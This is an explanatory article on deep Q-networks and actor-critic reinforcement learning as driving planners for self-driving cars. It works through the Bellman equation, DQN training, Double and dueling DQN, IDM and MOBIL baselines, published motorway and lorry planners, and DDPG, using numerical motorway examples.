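# Deep Q-networks and continuous-action reinforcement learning as driving planners: how they work and how reliable they are

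## What does a planner do in a self-driving car, and how can one be learned?

The planner in a self-driving car decides what the vehicle should do next, given a description of its surroundings. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to this task, so that the planner learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A deep Q-network (DQN) suits a planner that picks from a short list of manoeuvres, such as braking or moving one lane to the left, while actor-critic methods suit one that sets steering and acceleration on a continuous scale. Both methods depend on a learned estimate of how much reward an action will bring in the long run, and the planner's reliability depends largely on the accuracy of that estimate.

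### Between perception and control

In a conventional self-driving system, perception software turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the road and the vehicles on it. The planner uses that description to decide what the car should do, and a low-level controller turns the decision into steering, throttle and brake commands. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built a compact version for simulated city streets. A neural network labelled each pixel of the camera image as road, lane marking, moving object and so on. The planner was a set of written rules with five modes, from following the road to an emergency stop. It placed target positions a short way ahead of the car, and a standard feedback controller steered towards them. When perception could not find a drivable path, the planner and the controller failed too.

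Planners differ in how much they leave to the controller. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018), in *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN planner that made one decision per second for a lorry. To change lanes, it only changed the target lane of a separate steering model, which then took two to three seconds to complete the move. Other planners output the steering angle and acceleration directly, leaving the low-level controller much less to do.

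A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. A lorry 80 metres ahead is doing 24 m/s. In the middle lane, a faster car is 40 metres behind and doing 36 m/s. The planner can slow down and follow the lorry, pull out in front of the faster car, or wait for it to pass and then pull out. This is a planning problem because most of the consequences of the choice come several seconds later.

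### The scene as a Markov decision process

Such a problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the situation arose.

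For motorway driving, the state can be quite small. Hoel and colleagues used 27 numbers: the vehicle's own speed, whether there is a lane to the left and to the right, and the relative position, relative speed and lane of each of eight surrounding vehicles. Their planner had six actions. Four kept the lane and set the acceleration (hold speed, speed up, brake moderately, brake fully), and two changed lanes. The reward in each second was the distance covered as a fraction of the maximum possible. A lane change reduced the reward by 1, and a collision reduced it by 10.

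The planner's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards, each discounted more the later it comes:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Changing $\gamma$ can change which driving behaviour is best. Suppose the car's top speed is 30 m/s. It receives a reward of 24/30 = 0.8 per second behind the lorry and 1 per second on an open lane. Overtaking therefore brings a penalty of 1 for the lane change and a gain of 0.2 in every second that follows. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the value Hoel and colleagues used, the discounted gains over an endless drive sum to 20, far more than the penalty, so the car should overtake. With $\gamma$ = 0.5 they sum to only 0.4, so it should stay behind the lorry for ever.

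A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Solving a Markov decision process means finding the policy with the highest expected return.

### What the planner cannot see

The driver of the faster car may be about to ease off and let the self-driving car in, or to close the gap, and the cars' positions and speeds can be identical in both cases. The true state therefore includes the driver's intention, which no sensor measures. Strictly, this makes the scene a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner receives observations and has to infer the rest of the state.

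In simulation, a planner can do much better by estimating the hidden traits of other drivers. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, tested this on a simulated four-lane motorway, where a car had to cross from the rightmost lane to the leftmost within a set distance. Each of the other drivers had hidden parameters for traits such as aggressiveness. One planner continually updated its estimate of these parameters from how each vehicle moved. Compared with simpler planners that did not infer them, it typically halved the rate of unsafe situations (those in which someone had to brake hard) or raised the success rate by 50%. The setting was idealised, since the planner knew every position and speed exactly and the simulated drivers never collided.

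Many learned planners ignore the difficulty or handle it by taking the last few observations as input instead of only the latest. Hoel and colleagues found that the latest observation alone was enough, but the surrounding cars in their simulation never changed lanes, which removed much of the guesswork.

### The Q-function and the Bellman equation

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. If the policy afterwards is the best possible one, the function is written $Q^*$, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

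$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\middle|\, s,a \right]$$

The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$, averaged over the possible next states ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes this average). Because the equation relates each value to the values one step later, it doesn't have to include every future reward explicitly.

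The motorway scene illustrates this with numbers, ignoring the time spent speeding up and slowing down. A car in an open lane receives a reward of 1 per second indefinitely, so its return at $\gamma$ = 0.99 is 100. Pulling out when the middle lane is clear gives a reward of 1 − 1 = 0 in the first second and leads to that state, so its Q-value is 0.99 × 100 = 99. If the faster car needs eight seconds to get past and pulling out at once would cause a crash, the Q-value of pulling out is −10. The Q-value of staying in lane is 0.8 plus 0.99 times the value of the next state, where the best action is again to stay, until the lane clears. Working back from that moment gives about 97.5 for staying now, compared with 80 for following the lorry for ever.

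The figure of 97.5 already accounts for the overtaking that will happen eight seconds later. A planner that has learned the Q-function therefore doesn't need to simulate the future when it chooses an action. It only needs to compare the stored values of the available actions and pick the action with the highest one.

Whether this counts as "planning" depends partly on how the word is used. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, reserves the word for methods that use a model of the environment and calls methods without one "learning". It adds that both kinds of method work by looking ahead to future events and using what they find to update an estimate of value. Engineers who call a DQN a planner are referring to its job in the driving system.

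Unlike a DQN, Sunberg and Kochenderfer's planner ran a tree search. At each decision it simulated many possible continuations of the traffic around it and spent most effort on the promising ones. Such a search can rely less on stored values. *Approximation in Value Space* (2019), a textbook chapter by Dimitri Bertsekas, explains that the more steps a planner works out exactly, the less accurate its value estimate for the remaining steps has to be, at least in most practical cases. A DQN works out no steps this way, so if its network overrates pulling out in front of a fast car, no later calculation corrects the mistake. But it decides quickly, and once trained it needs no model of how other drivers behave.

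### Rules, imitation or reward

Engineers can build a planner by writing rules. They can inspect such a planner and trace the causes of its mistakes. But Hoel and colleagues point out that most existing methods target one kind of driving, so rules for a motorway are of no use on a road with oncoming traffic. They add that coding a response to every possible situation would be slow and error-prone, if it is feasible at all.

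Imitation learning replaces the rules with examples. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), by Codevilla and colleagues, people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals and pressed buttons to signal where they meant to turn. A network then learned to predict the driver's action from the camera image and the signal. The network can learn only from what the drivers did. These drivers tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so the network could not learn to obey either from their recordings.

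Reinforcement learning needs only a reward and somewhere to practise, without rules or examples to follow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that it might find better policies than human drivers use, because it optimises the long-term outcome of the car's own driving. Early results were discouraging. In 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the three approaches on simulated city drives with other traffic. In the town used for training, the rule-based system completed 77% of the drives, imitation 83% and reinforcement learning 7%. In an unfamiliar town, the figures were 24%, 38% and 2%. The reinforcement learner did worst even though it had practised for the equivalent of 12 days, while the imitator had learned from 14 hours of recordings.

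That result should be read with caution because the reinforcement learner worked from camera images and had to learn to see and plan at the same time. This is much harder than choosing a manoeuvre from 27 clean numbers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also noted that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, and that a realistic simulator was too slow for the usual search for good ones. The ranking has since changed. Li and colleagues report that CarPlanner was the first planner trained by reinforcement learning to beat the best imitation-based and rule-based planners on nuPlan, a large benchmark made from recorded real-world driving.

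### IDM and MOBIL, the standard rule-based drivers

Two sets of rules recur throughout this literature, both as the baseline that a learned planner should beat and as the drivers of the other cars in the simulation. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a vehicle's speed. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It gives the acceleration of a vehicle as

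$$\dot v = a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^2\right], \qquad d^* = d_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max} b}}$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ the speed its driver would like, $d$ the gap to the vehicle in front and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The first two terms in the bracket make the vehicle speed up towards $v_0$. The last makes it brake when the gap is smaller than the desired gap $d^*$, which consists of a minimum distance $d_0$, a time gap $T$ and an extra margin for closing in on a slower vehicle. The constants $a_{\max}$ and $b$ are the maximum acceleration and the comfortable braking rate.

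Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, list typical values. Their "normal" driver wants to drive at 120 km/h with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and has $d_0$ = 2 m, $a_{\max}$ = 1.4 m/s² and $b$ = 2 m/s². For the car 80 metres behind the lorry, the desired gap is about 101 metres, and the formula gives a braking rate of 1.7 m/s².

Lane changes follow a second rule, MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes"). It uses the IDM to work out what every affected vehicle's acceleration would be after the change, and applies two tests. The new follower must not have to brake harder than a safe limit $b_{\text{safe}}$, about 4 m/s². And the change must bring enough benefit:

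$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The letters $c$, $n$ and $o$ stand for the car itself, its new follower and its old follower. A tilde marks the acceleration after the lane change, and $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ is a small threshold. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much weight the two followers get.

Suppose the faster car's driver has the values Kesting and colleagues give for an "aggressive" driver, the middle lane is clear ahead, and no car follows in the right-hand lane. If the faster car is 40 metres back, pulling out would force it to brake at 7.7 m/s², and MOBIL forbids the change. At 60 metres, it would have to brake at only 3.1 m/s², and the change passes the safety test. The car pulling out would gain 2.2 m/s² of acceleration and the faster car would lose 3.7 m/s², so a driver with $p$ = 0 would change lanes but one with $p$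 = 1 would not.

This is a reasonable but limited baseline. MOBIL compares accelerations at a single instant, so it cannot plan to slow slightly now to reach a better gap later. Its parameters are also mostly set by convention. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) still takes them from earlier literature, because lane changes are too rare in recorded motorway data to fit them reliably.

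The pair has a more serious limit as a model of other people. Kesting and colleagues state that such models assume rational drivers who are programmed to avoid collisions, and that any crashes in the simulation have no explanatory or predictive power. A planner that trains among IDM drivers therefore gets no realistic practice with inattentive ones.

### Why the training happens in simulators

A reinforcement learner has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, which on a real motorway would cause crashes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give further reasons not to train with real cars: even one instrumented car is expensive, a single car will not encounter enough rare events, and some scenes, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage.

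Highway-env is a lightweight simulator that draws traffic from above and provides the planner with numbers instead of images. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists ten tasks, including motorway driving, merging, roundabouts and parking. By default, the motorway task has four lanes, 50 vehicles and one decision per second, and an episode lasts 40 seconds. The other vehicles follow IDM and MOBIL. According to the foundation's *Behavior* page, their default desired acceleration is 3 m/s² and their desired braking is 5 m/s², both higher than the 2 and 3 m/s² that Kesting and colleagues use for an aggressive driver.

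CARLA, the simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced with their comparison, renders towns in 3D and simulates camera images, weather, pedestrians and vehicle physics. It is far slower to run but covers everything from perception to control. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) examined around 100 papers that used CARLA and found that over 80% relied on methods that learn without a model of the environment, such as DQN and the actor-critic method SAC.

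Simulated traffic does not have to be typical. Hoel and colleagues made the surrounding cars in their simulation change speed much more often than cars on a real motorway do, so that their planner would have enough examples of sudden braking to learn from.

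## How does a deep Q-network choose driving manoeuvres?

A deep Q-network takes a description of the traffic as input and estimates the return that would follow each available manoeuvre. The planner carries out the manoeuvre with the highest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the method on video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Because the network has one output per action, it estimates the return for every action in a single pass, whereas some earlier designs took the action as an input along with the state and had to run once for each action.

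Choosing a manoeuvre is therefore easy once the network can estimate Q-values accurately, which is the difficult part. Nobody can supply the correct Q-value of, for example, pulling out in front of a faster car as a training example, so training relies on the Bellman equation.

### The loss function

If the network's estimates were exactly right, the two sides of the Bellman equation would agree for every action in every state. Training measures how far apart they are and changes the network to narrow the gap. With $\theta$ standing for the network's weights, the loss is

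$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The last term is the network's current estimate for the action the car took. Everything before it is the target, which is the reward the car received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. That value is itself an estimate, so the method is said to bootstrap. It comes from the target network, an older copy of the network with weights $\theta^-$. If the episode ended at this step, for instance in a crash, there is no next action and the target is $r$.

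### One training step

Each decision in the simulator typically brings one round of training:

1. The planner acts. With probability $\epsilon$ it picks a random action, and otherwise it picks the action with the highest estimated value. This rule goes by the name of epsilon-greedy exploration.
2. The training program stores the transition (state, action, reward and next state) in the replay buffer.
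3. It draws a random batch of past transitions from the buffer, often 32 of them.
4. It computes the target for each transition, using the target network.
5. It adjusts the weights $\theta$ slightly to reduce the squared errors. At fixed intervals it also copies $\theta$ into the target network.

The random actions matter because training cannot correct the estimate for an action the planner never tries. In most set-ups, all choices are random at first, and $\epsilon$ then falls to a small value such as 0.1.

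Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for the replay buffer. Each transition can be used in many updates, which makes better use of the data. Consecutive moments of a drive are strongly correlated, and sampling at random from the buffer breaks up the correlation. The buffer also damps a feedback loop between the planner's choices and its training data. A planner that currently chooses the left lane most often gathers most of its new data there, and if it switches lanes, the new data shift too. Mixing in older transitions makes this shift more gradual. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance on the games deteriorated severely without the buffer.

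Older versions of the planner chose many of the stored actions, and others were random. A DQN can still learn from them because the target depends on the best next action, not the one the car actually took next. This makes it an off-policy method.

A revised version of the algorithm introduced the separate target network in 2015. The main network's weights change at every step, so targets computed from them would shift too. The target network is a copy whose weights are frozen for a while, which keeps the targets fixed during that time.

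### An update with numbers

In the motorway scene, suppose the faster car will be past in one more second. The self-driving car stays behind the lorry and receives a reward of 0.8. In the next state the middle lane is clear. Training is about half done, and the target network values pulling out in that next state at 90 and staying at 79. The network being trained values the action just taken, staying, at 82. The target is then

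$$y = 0.8 + 0.99 \times 90 = 89.9$$

and the error is 89.9 − 82 = 7.9. The update moves the weights in the direction that raises the estimate, by an amount proportional to the error and to a small learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

If the values were stored in a table, a learning rate of 0.1 would move this entry from 82 to 82.79 and leave the others unchanged. A network has no separate entries, so the weight change that raises this estimate also raises the estimates for similar scenes, such as one with the lorry a few metres closer. This lets a DQN handle scenes that don't exactly match any it was trained on, but it also spreads errors from one scene to similar ones.

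The correct value of staying here is 98.8, so the target was also too low. The target can only improve once the estimate for the next state has risen from 90 towards its true value of 99. In this way, information about a reward spreads from later states back to earlier ones.

If the car pulls out at once and the faster car hits it, the target is −10, with no estimate of future reward. If the network had valued pulling out at 85, the error is −95. Many implementations limit how much such a large error can change the network. Hoel and colleagues clipped every error to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so an overestimate of 95 led to no larger a correction than an overestimate of 1. The planner would then need many similar transitions to unlearn the mistake.

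### Double DQN and dueling networks

Two modifications recur in driving planners. Double DQN changes the target. Taking a maximum over imperfect estimates favours the ones that are too high, and van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, reduced the resulting bias by using one network to choose the next action and the other to value it:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

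In the example above, suppose the network being trained gives staying a value of 86 and pulling out a value of 84 in the next state. Staying has the higher value, so the target uses the target network's value for staying, which is 79. The target becomes 0.8 + 0.99 × 79 = 79.0 instead of 89.9. The ordinary target happens to be closer to the true value here, because the method's benefit holds only on average. A value that is too high by accident in one network enters the target only if the other network also gives that action the highest value. The method needs no extra network, because a DQN already keeps two sets of weights.

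A dueling network changes the inside of the network and leaves the training algorithm as it was. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the later layers into two streams. One estimates a value $V$ for the state as a whole, and the other an advantage $A$ for each action. The output layer combines them:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \left(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'}A(s,a')\right)$$

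Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Without the subtraction, the network could add any constant to $V$ and take it away from every $A$ without changing the result, so the two parts would have no fixed meaning. That version also performed poorly in practice.

The idea suits driving because the choice of action often hardly matters. Under the reward scheme used so far, staying in the middle lane of an empty motorway is worth 100 and changing to either side is worth 99. The advantages are only 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, so nearly all the network has to learn is the value of the state. In the right-hand lane with the faster car closing in, staying is worth 97.5, while changing left causes a crash and changing right leaves the road, each worth −10. The advantages are then about 72, −36 and −36. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network trained on the driving game Enduro. Its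 advantage stream responded to the image only when there were cars immediately in front.

In their test on a simple maze, where they could compute the true values, both kinds of network learned at about the same speed when there were five actions. With ten or twenty actions, most of them useless duplicates, the dueling network was more accurate. Motorway planners usually have three to six actions, so the gain there may be modest. However, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2020), in *Dueling Deep Q Network for Highway Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, reported more reward from a dueling network than from a plain DQN on a three-lane motorway with five actions. But they plotted only one curve for each, and DQN results can vary a lot between training runs.

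### A lorry among eight cars

The lorry planner of Hoel and colleagues, for example, used Double DQN without dueling. The simulated lorry was 16.5 metres long and had a top speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h). Eight cars surrounded it on three lanes. Those ahead drove at 60 to 85 km/h and those behind at 95 to 120 km/h, so the planner had to overtake slower cars and account for faster ones approaching from behind. Each episode covered 800 metres, or 32 seconds at full speed.

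The planner had two versions, both with the same 27 inputs and one decision per second. The first had three actions (stay in lane, change left, change right), and the Intelligent Driver Model set its speed. The second also controlled its speed, using the six actions described earlier: accelerate at 2 m/s², hold speed, brake at 2 m/s², brake at 9 m/s², and change left or change right at constant speed.

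Besides the distance covered and the penalties for collisions and lane changes, the reward included two other penalties. The lorry lost 10 points for coming within 4.8 metres of another vehicle, the same as for a crash, but the episode continued. It also lost 10 points for choosing a lane that did not exist, which ended the episode. The lane-change penalty was necessary because without it the lorry drove between two lanes.

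Training began after 50,000 steps of random driving had partly filled the buffer, which held up to 500,000 transitions. $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first 500,000 steps, after which the lorry still made a random choice about once every ten seconds. The target network received a new copy of the weights every 30,000 steps, or about 65 times in a run of 2 million. Each copy lets the estimates take account of roughly one more second of the future, so 65 copies are enough to cover twice the length of an episode.

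Training data can easily mislead a DQN. For example, one planner was meant for endless motorways, but every simulated drive stopped after 800 metres, where the future return drops to zero. None of the network's 27 inputs indicates how far the lorry has travelled. Hoel and colleagues therefore left the final transition of each successful episode out of the replay buffer, so the network learned as if the road had no end.

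They trained each version with two kinds of network, convolutional and fully connected, and ran every combination with five random seeds. Most runs lasted 2 million steps, but those of the fully connected planner that controlled its own speed lasted 3 million. Every 50,000 steps, they tested the planner on 1,000 new random episodes. The performance index in the results below is the share of the 800 metres completed, multiplied by the planner's average speed divided by that of a lorry driven by IDM and MOBIL in the same episode.

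| What the planner controls | Network | Episodes without a collision | Performance index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | Convolutional | 100% | 1.01 |
| Lane changes and speed | Convolutional | 100% | 1.10 |
| Lane changes | Fully connected | 98% | 0.98 |
| Lane changes and speed | Fully connected | 86% | 0.96 |

With the convolutional network, the planner that only changed lanes did about as well as MOBIL, and the one that also controlled its speed was 10% faster. Hoel and colleagues conclude that decisions about speed and lane should not be completely separate. The comparison is reasonably fair, since they set MOBIL's politeness factor to 0 so that, like the planners, it ignored the delay it caused to others. But the faster planner was trained on the kind of traffic it was tested on, while MOBIL's settings came from the literature.

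The two planners learned in different orders. The lane-changing planner soon learned that lane changes can cause crashes, and after 100,000 steps it always stayed in lane. It finished every episode but often stayed behind slow cars. It did not learn to overtake when that was safe until around 600,000 steps, and in the end it changed lanes in about 1% of its decisions. The planner with control over speed started by accelerating most of the time, which brings immediate reward, and ran into the cars in front. It stopped crashing at about 400,000 steps.

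Hoel and colleagues also trained both convolutional planners in a new simulation, where the task was to overtake a slow vehicle on a road with oncoming traffic. The planners needed no retuning, and both overtook in every test episode without a collision.

### Why the order of the cars made such a difference

The fully connected planner with control over speed still crashed in 14% of episodes at the end of training. A longer run of 20 million steps gave the same result, so too little training did not cause the crashes.

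The likely explanation is the way the input lists the other cars. Three of the 27 numbers describe the lorry and the lanes, and the other 24 describe the eight cars, with three numbers for each. The same traffic scene can appear in 40,320 different forms, depending on the order in which the cars are listed, but the correct action is the same for all of them. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position in the list, so learning to brake for a slow vehicle listed third does not teach it to brake for one listed fourth.

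The convolutional network applies the same weights to each car. Its first layer passes the three numbers for each car through 32 filters, and a second layer processes each car's 32 results, still separately. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value of each of the 32 features across the eight cars. For example, one feature might come to measure how urgently a car ahead requires braking, and pooling would keep the value for the most urgent case. Because the largest value doesn't depend on the order of the cars, swapping two cars in the list doesn't change the result. The network then combines the 32 pooled numbers with the three describing the lorry and the lanes to compute the Q-values.

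The convolutional design also makes the network far smaller. With the layer sizes that Hoel and colleagues give, the six-action convolutional network has about 3,900 weights and the fully connected one about 280,000. They attribute the convolutional network's results to both its smaller size and its insensitivity to input order. Their experiment cannot separate the two effects because they did not test a small network that was sensitive to order.

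More input does not always improve a planner. In *Deep Q-Network Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Ronecker and Zhu (2023) compared a planner that received the relative position and speed of every vehicle with one with a limited range of view. The planner with the limited view did better. A third planner received the traffic as a grid, like a map centred on the car. Its results varied least during training, but it often stayed behind slower cars and completed fewer episodes of the overtaking task than the other two. In the final test, though, the best policy for each kind of input completed every overtaking episode.

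### Manoeuvres, target points and motion primitives

A Q-network can choose from any finite list of actions, which need not be manoeuvres. The actions on the list determine how much of the driving is left to other software.

The lorry planner left the steering to a separate model, so the Q-network could not affect how gentle or abrupt a lane change was. This keeps the list of manoeuvres short, but it ties the learned values to one controller. If another controller took five seconds to change lanes instead of two to three, a gap that the network had learned to value highly might close before the lorry finished moving into it.

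Ronecker and Zhu use a Q-network that combines Double DQN and dueling to choose a target point for a trajectory planner. Each action stands for a lane and a distance factor. The factor is in effect a time in seconds, which is multiplied by the car's speed to give the distance to the target. At 30 m/s, a factor of 2 puts the target 60 metres ahead, and a factor of 4 puts it 120 metres ahead, for a gentler lane change. The trajectory planner fits a smooth curve from the car to the target with as little curvature as possible, which keeps the sideways acceleration low. The network can revise the target five times a second. A simple formula similar to the IDM controls the speed instead of the network, matching the speed of the car in front and keeping a safe distance.

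They argue that this should make it easier to move from simulation to a real car, because choosing a target does not depend on the vehicle's physics. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it. Their simulated car followed every trajectory without error, because they assumed that a good controller can do nearly as well in practice.

A motion primitive specifies still more of the driving in advance. It is a short piece of trajectory, stored with the steering and speed commands that produce it. *Motion Primitives as the Action Space of Deep Q-Learning* (Schneider, Pedrosa and colleagues) builds its primitives from a model of a car that includes tyre slip. Some primitives keep speed and steering angle constant, such as driving straight ahead at 20 km/h. Others take the car from one such steady state to another, and these transitions are the network's actions. After each transition,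 the car holds its new speed and steering angle for half a second before the network chooses again. A low-level controller only has to correct small deviations from a path the car is known to be able to follow.

Not every primitive in such a list can follow every other. For example, a car already in its fastest steady state cannot accelerate to a faster one. In the smallest set, which had three steady states and fifteen actions, one state allowed only three of the actions. The network still outputs a value for all fifteen, so the program sets the values of the impossible ones to minus infinity. It has to do this both when choosing an action and when computing the training target, because otherwise the maximum could be the value of an action the car cannot take.

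Schneider and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated road network, where the car had to reach a goal without leaving the road. They compared it with a graph search, which tries out sequences of primitives until it finds one that reaches the goal. The DQN took 17.7 milliseconds on average to plan a route and the search took 0.98 seconds, counting only the cases that the search solved. With more than a few primitives, the search often exceeded its 10-second limit. But the DQN had done its computation beforehand, for one map and one goal, and the researchers say that other street layouts would require retraining.

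A longer list of primitives allows finer control but gives the network more to learn. On the harder of the two routes, the DQN did worse with 19 steady states than with ten. Adding speed control to the lorry planners made the convolutional one faster but raised the fully connected one's collision rate from 2% to 14%. Leaving more to conventional software limits both what a planner can gain and the damage a poorly trained network can do.

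### Designs from 2026

Q-networks still choose lanes in current research designs. Three designs from the summer of 2026 are similar to the lorry planner but divide the work differently.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with five actions: go faster, hold the speed, slow down, change left or change right. CARLA's standard vehicle control carries them out. The design has up to eleven Q-networks, and a rule based on safe distances selects which to use. For two-lane driving, the input has 29 numbers. Twenty-five are the positions, speeds and headings of the car and four others. The remaining four are the current lane, the target lane, the desired speed, and whether the car is near the line between two lanes. These four allow the network to detect when a lane change is already under way.

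The order of the cars is not a problem here because each place in the list has a fixed role, such as the vehicle ahead in the same lane. When no vehicle fills a role, Yan and colleagues put an imaginary one there, at the edge of the car's range of view. It drives at the speed limit if it is in front and stands still if it is behind, so it is not an obstacle in either case.

The other two designs still use a Q-network to choose the lane, but they set acceleration with an actor, a second network that outputs numbers on a continuous scale. A fixed list of accelerations is coarse. The lorry planner could brake at 2 or 9 m/s² but at nothing in between, and each additional braking level would need another output.

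In Zhang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control*, the two networks decide together, using a design known as a parametrised deep Q-network. For each of the three lane options $k$, the actor proposes a forward and a sideways acceleration, written $A_k(s)$. The Q-network rates the three complete proposals, and the planner picks the best:

$$k^* = \arg\max_{k}\, Q\big(s,\,k,\,A_k(s)\big)$$

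The planner sends only the accelerations to the vehicle. The lane option limits the sideways acceleration, which must be between 0.01 and 0.3 m/s² to the left for a left lane change and within 0.01 m/s² of zero for staying in lane. There is no separate steering model, so the planner must also move the car across and straighten it. The 24 inputs describe four other vehicles and the car's position on a two-lane road. They also include the distance to the centre of the lane that a hand-written rule marks as ideal, based on which lane's leading vehicle is faster.

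*Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses separate networks to choose the lane and the acceleration, at different rates. A dueling Double DQN decides every two seconds whether to move left, move right or stay in lane. An actor trained with TD3 sets the acceleration every tenth of a second. Each network has its own reward and replay buffer. The actor receives the current lane choice as an input, so it can adjust the speed to suit it.

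Their Q-network also uses more information than the current positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. A separate model, trained on recorded motorway traffic, predicts where the leading vehicles will be one and two seconds later. MOBIL and a network trained to imitate human drivers' lane changes both estimate how suitable each lane change is. The Q-network receives all of this in compressed form and makes the final choice of lane.

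## How are continuous steering and acceleration learned?

A DQN chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so it needs a list of actions to compare. Steering and acceleration can take any value within a range, which a list can only approximate. DDPG, TD3 and SAC train a second network, the actor, to output the commands, and keep the Q-network as a critic that estimates their value. Two less common methods still choose the highest-valued action, but structure the Q-function so that its maximum is easy to find.

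### What a list of commands would cost

The simplest way to control steering and acceleration with a DQN is to divide each command into levels. With 21 levels for each, the network needs 21 × 21 = 441 outputs. Halving the step size gives 41 levels for each and 1,681 outputs. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015), which introduced DDPG, gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, where even three levels per joint make 2,187 combinations. The paper adds that so many actions are difficult to explore, and that treating them as a list discards information about how they relate to each other. Nothing in a DQN's output layer indicates that 7° of steering lies between 0° and 14°.

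Coarse resolution is a bigger problem for discrete commands than the number of outputs, which a modern network could handle because a car has only two or three commands. In *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2025), which used CARLA, the steering command covered 70° to either side, so twenty-one equal levels would be 7° apart. For a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase travelling at 30 m/s, simple geometry gives a sideways acceleration of about 41 m/s² at 7°. That is roughly four times what tyres can provide, so even the smallest steering correction would make the car skid. Designers could space the levels unevenly or narrow the range at high speed, but they would have to know in advance which values matter.

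Lillicrap and colleagues point out that searching the whole range of actions for the best one would require a separate optimisation at every step, which is too slow with a large network.

### DDPG: a network in place of the maximum

DDPG trains an actor, written $\mu(s;\phi)$ with weights $\phi$, to output the action that the critic values most. It is deterministic, meaning that the same state always produces the same action. The critic takes the action as an input along with the state and has a single output, the Q-value. If the actor does its job, its output is close to the best action, and it can take the place of the maximum in the DQN target:

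$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \mu(s';\phi^-);\ \theta^-\big)$$

The weights $\phi^-$ and $\theta^-$ belong to target copies of the actor and the critic. The critic's loss is the same squared error as in a DQN.

The actor has no target of its own, since nobody knows the correct steering angle. It learns from the slope of the critic, which is how much the estimated value would change if a command changed slightly. The chain rule converts this slope into a change in the actor's weights:

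$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a;\theta)\big|_{a=\mu(s;\phi)}\ \nabla_\phi\, \mu(s;\phi)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. Suppose the car is closing in on the lorry, the actor outputs an acceleration of −0.5 m/s², and the critic's slope for acceleration is −2 at that point. Each additional 1 m/s² of acceleration would lower the estimated return by about 2 points, so the update makes the actor brake slightly harder in this scene. If the slope for steering is zero, the steering stays the same. Over many updates, the output moves toward higher estimated return until the slope reaches zero or the command reaches its limit.

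Updating an actor this way is weaker than taking a true maximum. A DQN compares every action on its list, while an actor only makes small changes to its current action that increase the value. For example, suppose a car is level with another one and needs to move into its lane. It can speed up and use the gap in front, or slow down and use the gap behind. Both have a high value, and holding the speed has a low one. An actor that begins by braking slightly will learn to brake more, even if passing the other car has a higher value.

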